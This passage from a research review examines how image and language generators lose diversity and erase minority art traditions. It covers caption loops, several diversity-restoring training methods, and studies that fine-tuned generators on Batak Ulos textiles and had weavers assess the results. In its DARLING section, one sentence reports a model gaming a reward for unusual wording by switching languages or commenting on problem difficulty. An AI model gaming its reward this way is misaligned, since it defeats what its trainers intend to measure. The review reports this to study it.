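The convergence seems robust, since it appeared with all 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models. The describing model explained about 14% of the variation in how much the meaning changed from one round to the next, and the image generator only 0.2%. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif hundreds of rounds later, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. Hintze attributes the motifs to the training data, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of".

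Hintze and colleagues cite classic experiments that found similar drift in people. Participants reproduced a story or drawing from memory and passed it along a chain, and the content moved toward what they already found familiar. The model loops have no matching human chain, so we can't tell from them whether models drift faster or further than people.

Very few people use image generators as this experiment did, in a loop that kept only the latest description. A person who wants a Kurpie cut-out remembers the request and can reject a picture of a lighthouse. An automated system that draws, describes and revises its own pictures is closer to the experiment, but it can keep the original request and check each version against it.

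The results are more relevant to any step in which a description replaces an image or a name. If a model describes a Kurpie cut-out as "a symmetrical paper tree with birds", the name of the tradition is lost after one round, not 100. Baidu's practice of having a model write all its training captions carries this risk, as does a prompt rewriter that replaces a local term with a general one. The describing model mattered more than the image generator in the results, which suggests that better captions would do more to prevent this drift than a better generator would.

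## Attempts to restore diversity

A remedy can also test a proposed cause, because if changing one part of a system restores lost variety, that part probably contributed to the loss. Verbalized Sampling recovered some of the variety in tuned models' poems by changing only the prompt, so the models could still write the less typical poems. Correcting the reward in diffusion models and retaining real data during retraining tested other proposed causes in the same way. But most researchers measure general variety, which a remedy can increase without helping any minority tradition.

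### Keeping the variety of the first training run

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to the narrow content of fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on stories that are mostly about girls in cottages learns to write about girls in cottages as well as to follow instructions.

Their method separates the choice of content from the writing. Before the first training run, a language model tags each passage of the training text with details such as its topic, location and people. The new model learns to produce the tags as well as the text. During fine-tuning it sees tags for each example answer, but training almost entirely ignores its errors in predicting them. It therefore learns how to write an answer from given tags, with little pressure to change which tags it would choose. If *x* is the request, *z* the tags and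 *y* the answer, the aim is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where *R*, the choice of tags, comes from the first training run and *Q*, the writing, comes from fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both.

To measure diversity, the researchers had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model gave each story a one-word label for eight attributes, such as location, genre and cultural context, and the score is the average entropy of the labels:

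| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with tags | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of 85% is the best of the three. Average accuracy on standard tests stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning.

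In a controlled experiment that supports the explanation, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote less varied stories. With tags, this effect was much weaker. The finding agrees with the Olmo results, in which most of the Think model's loss of diversity came from imitating examples. Springer and colleagues did not test preference tuning.

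The benefit to minority traditions is less certain. Cultural context was only one of the eight attributes, and the method is meant to restore the proportions of the first training run, in which a minority tradition is rare by definition. The tags may also change little besides names. In one example, the model chose the tags "LOCATION:Baghdad" and "ENTITY:Mir Hussein", then began a story about a young woman named Amira in "a quiet corner of the world". Apart from the names, nothing in the opening suggests Baghdad. Blanking out the names and places, as Bhatt and colleagues did, would show whether the rest of the stories became more varied.

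Developers could add tags for literary form or tradition, but they would have to retrain the model from scratch. Tagging the text took about three days on eight processors, longer than the two days needed to train the largest model.

### Rewarding answers that differ

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that changes the reward used in training. A model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier decides which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

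Before reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 5.28 on a benchmark that counts distinct answers. Training on quality alone reduced the average to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. DARLING's answers also won more often when GPT-4o judged quality (55.2% compared with 48.7%). Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to reduce variety, and most of the loss in this experiment came from rewarding quality alone.

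The researchers also tested the effect of dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which can magnify small differences in taste. Dropping this step raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 with the diversity reward, but only from 2.08 to 2.28 when only quality was rewarded. The division made the diversity reward less effective but was not the main cause of the lost diversity.

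Whether such a reward would protect a minority tradition depends on which differences the classifier detects. Suppose seven of eight poems are rhymed quatrains with a quality score of 0.9, and the eighth, in a minority form, scores 0.5. If the classifier treats the quatrains as equivalent, each differs from only one of the other seven poems and earns 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. The minority poem differs from all seven and earns the full 0.5, so training favours it. But if the quatrains have seven different subjects and the classifier treats them all as different, they earn 0.9 each. Training would then encourage varied subjects while removing the minority form.

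The second outcome seems more likely for poetic form, because DARLING's classifier classifies responses by meaning. In a printed example with a similar limitation, Llama 3.3 70B was asked four times where to buy a leather wallet and always answered Amazon. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, which are more varied answers but all established brands.

Rewarding unusual wording is a poor substitute. When the reward counted four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the number of distinct answers reached only 3.59. On mathematics problems, the model often exploited this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

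### Steering image generators

An earlier method for images adjusts the picture while the generator is making it. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, estimated the finished picture at every fifth denoising step. They then changed the direction of the next step:

new direction = usual direction + α∇V(x, G) − β∇V(x, E)

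Here *V* is the Vendi score, *x* the estimated picture, *G* the pictures generated so far and *E* a few real photographs. ∇ marks the change that would raise the score fastest. The α term moves the picture away from those in *G*, and the β term moves it toward those in *E*.

The researchers tested this on everyday objects from different world regions, using two real photographs per object. F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better:

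| Guidance | Average F1 | Worst region's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.364 | 0.322 |
| Away from earlier outputs | 0.399 | 0.356 |
| Toward real photographs | 0.446 | 0.427 |
| Both | 0.455 | 0.444 |

The real photographs alone produced about 86% of the improvement in Africa, the worst region. Pushing outputs to differ from one another without these photographs led to unrealistic shapes and black-and-white pictures, which can still raise a Vendi score. A few well-chosen real works might therefore help a minority tradition more than a general push for diversity.

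With four photographs per object, however, choosing them from the right region raised the worst region's F1 only from 0.437 to 0.445. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from showing the generator real cars or cooking pots from any region. Examples from the right tradition would presumably matter more for a Kurpie cut-out, but Askari Hemmat and colleagues did not test art.

*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, October 2026) lets users choose what should vary between pictures, such as artistic style or dog breed. It trains a language model to turn one prompt into several that differ in that respect. The model is rewarded for the diversity of the resulting pictures, measured by a Vendi score based on an encoder that compares them only in the chosen respect. It is penalized for ignoring the original prompt, writing long prompts and producing pictures that score poorly on HPSv3,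 a model that predicts human preferences.

Across four image generators, T-DIG, which rewrites prompts, raised the requested kind of diversity to 2.3 times its usual level, while the match with the original prompt fell by less than 2%. Raters found its sets of pictures more varied than each rival method's in 64% to 96% of comparisons. The generators' weights did not change, and all the pictures in a set started from the same noise, so the variety came from the wording of the prompts alone. Even a language model not trained for this task achieved more than half the gain when given the same instructions. Generators can evidently produce a much wider range of pictures than they do by default, and a prompt rewriter can widen that range as well as narrow it.

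T-DIG could help someone who knows to ask for regional styles of papercutting, if the language model can name and describe them and the generator can draw them. The penalty based on HPSv3 could work against this. Real paintings scored about 5.9 on HPSv3, while default pictures from Qwen-Image, one of the generators, averaged 11.6. A set that scored five points below the default would have its reward cut by 0.25, about as much as T-DIG's average gain in diversity on Qwen-Image. Khanuja and colleagues also warn that users could request variation in ethnicity and get stereotypes. They did not test named artistic traditions.

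### Fine-tuning on Ulos textiles

Two studies tried a more direct remedy, training a generator on examples from a single tradition, such as ulos, the textiles that the Batak people of North Sumatra use in ceremonies like weddings and funerals. The ulos researchers, most of them at a technology institute in Indonesia, wanted to create new motifs for weavers as well as reproduce old ones.

Simanjuntak, Purba and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles*, collected 88 motif fragments (56 Toba, 24 Karo and 8 Simalungun). They expanded the set to 299 images by rotating and flipping the fragments and changing their brightness. They then fine-tuned two old generators on these images: Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Protogen, which had more prior training on stylised pictures. Each generator then altered an existing motif according to a prompt.

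Protogen's outputs were much closer to the real motifs than Stable Diffusion's. When rearranging a motif, Protogen had an FID of 58.8 at the setting that changed the input least, while Stable Diffusion's was mostly above 300. Both had the same training images, so the starting model also mattered, and a shortage of Ulos pictures can't explain the difference between them.

These scores don't show that Protogen captured the range of Ulos. Training penalised each output for its distance from the nearest training motif, so an exact copy would have no penalty. The setting with the best FID, 54.2, had an Inception Score of only 1.13. An Inception Score is 1 when a classifier makes the same prediction for every picture, so the outputs may have varied very little. But the classifier recognises everyday objects and could miss differences between textiles.

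The prompts could also have narrowed the results. Two of the three tests included instructions to avoid green, orange and yellow, although one of the real motifs in the later study is green and orange.

In the later study, *Multimodal Conditioning of Fine-Tuned Stable Diffusion XL*, Simanjuntak, Sianipar and colleagues (2026) selected 125 motif images and expanded them to 431. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They also tried guiding the generator with detailed descriptions from a vision-language model and with maps of each motif's layout. Each addition alone improved FID, but using both gave the worst score, 330 compared with 270 for the best version. FID is unreliable with so few real images, so the ranking is tentative.

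### Why a plausible motif may be unweavable

In the Protogen study, three experienced weavers chose the outputs from Protogen and Stable Diffusion that followed Ulos conventions and could be woven by hand. They favoured Protogen's more restrained outputs and criticised many of Stable Diffusion's for broken symmetry and for vertical patterns that went against the customary horizontal flow. The paper calls these motifs "technically unweavable". One weaver said vertical patterns would need more warp spacers, making it harder to set up the loom and count the threads.

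A weaver on a traditional Batak loom generally builds a pattern row by row, choosing which lengthwise threads each crosswise thread passes over. If a motif has 72 rows and its top half mirrors its bottom half, the weaver needs at most 36 different selections of threads. Small errors that break the symmetry in every row can raise that number to 72, even if a casual viewer hardly notices them. The generator's training did not penalise this extra work.

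The researchers may have caused part of the problem. They asked for a "symmetrical vertical layout" in their prompts, which the paper's conclusion calls intrinsic to Ulos, although the weavers described the customary flow as horizontal. Consulting weavers before writing the prompts might have prevented this.

### Expert and public ratings

Thirty members of the public also compared the two generators, and 67%, 93% and 97% of them preferred Protogen in the three tests. The weavers also preferred Protogen, but only they assessed whether the motifs could be made. The public vote only compared generated pictures with each other, so it can't show whether either is a good Ulos.

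In the later study, nine weavers in one village, with 2 to 40 years of experience, rated motifs for authenticity and weavability on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Motifs with altered shapes averaged 3.5 to 4.0. Dense, complex motifs scored highest, at nearly 4.5 on both measures. Thirty members of the public rated appearance and Ulos character, and their averages were also above 3 in every test.

Simanjuntak and colleagues report that both groups' ratings were significantly above the midpoint. For the weavers, the p-value was 0.007, about what this test gives when all nine people score above 3. This is good evidence that these weavers approved of the motifs, but little evidence of how close the motifs came to real work.

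The questionnaires' internal consistency was 0.991 out of 1. The researchers take this as a sign of reliability, but it could also mean that people who liked the motifs gave them high marks on every question. If so, the weavability scores may partly reflect general approval. Weaving a few of the motifs would be a better test of weavability.

The weavers also considered the outputs sufficiently diverse, but neither study compared the outputs' variety with that of real textiles. In a fair comparison, weavers would rate equal numbers of real and generated motifs without knowing which were which. The comparison should also include whole cloths, because a generator trained on fragments could draw each motif well but arrange them badly. The Ulos Harungguan, for example, combines all the other motifs in one textile.

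### Whether to include more minority art

The usual argument for inclusion is that generators can't draw what rarely appears in their training data. The experiments on language filters support this argument, since encoders trained on data from more languages recognised more of the world's landmarks. Taylor and colleagues accept that filtering out non-Western art can harm its representation, but warn that greater inclusion can make other harms worse.

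Images whose captions mention women, for example, are overrepresented among those that the LAION predictor scores highly, and Taylor and colleagues expect that including more of them could worsen the abuse of women through AI-generated sexual images.

Just 25 websites supplied about 52% of the images that scored at least 6.5 on the predictor, including DeviantArt and Redbubble, where independent artists share or sell their work. Taylor and colleagues argue that these artists' work may be driving the development of a technology that some of them have lost jobs to, and that they never agreed to this. The count of websites indicates whose pictures the filter favours, but doesn't measure how much any artist lost. Taylor and colleagues want developers to say which visual qualities or cultures a model favours instead of seeking a better universal measure of beauty. Artists could then choose a model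 that suits them.

Earlier sections show why communities might answer differently. Jude Barlow objected that the dot painting was not Ngunnawal art. Suitable training images might correct that mistake if the Ngunnawal agreed to supply them. At Papunya, some people objected to paintings that exposed secret knowledge, and a more accurate generator would make that problem worse. Some communities may prefer to be left out, as a participant in *Back to the Communities* suggested. But people in Prasad and colleagues' workshops chose to use generators to make new kinds of Mughal miniature.

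Better fidelity would also make imitations harder to detect. A generator trained on enough real examples might avoid the kind of mistake that exposed the supposed Wandjina rock painting, leaving buyers with less protection from fakes. Accurate generators may therefore be a greater threat than inaccurate ones to artists who sell their work.

Fine-tuning offers a partial compromise. LoRA keeps its added weights separate from the main model, so a group of weavers could keep the weights trained on their work private, decide who uses them and delete them later. Removing a tradition's images from a general model after training is much harder. But the Protogen study needed only 88 motif fragments, and an outsider could gather that many from museum websites and fine-tune a model without asking anyone.
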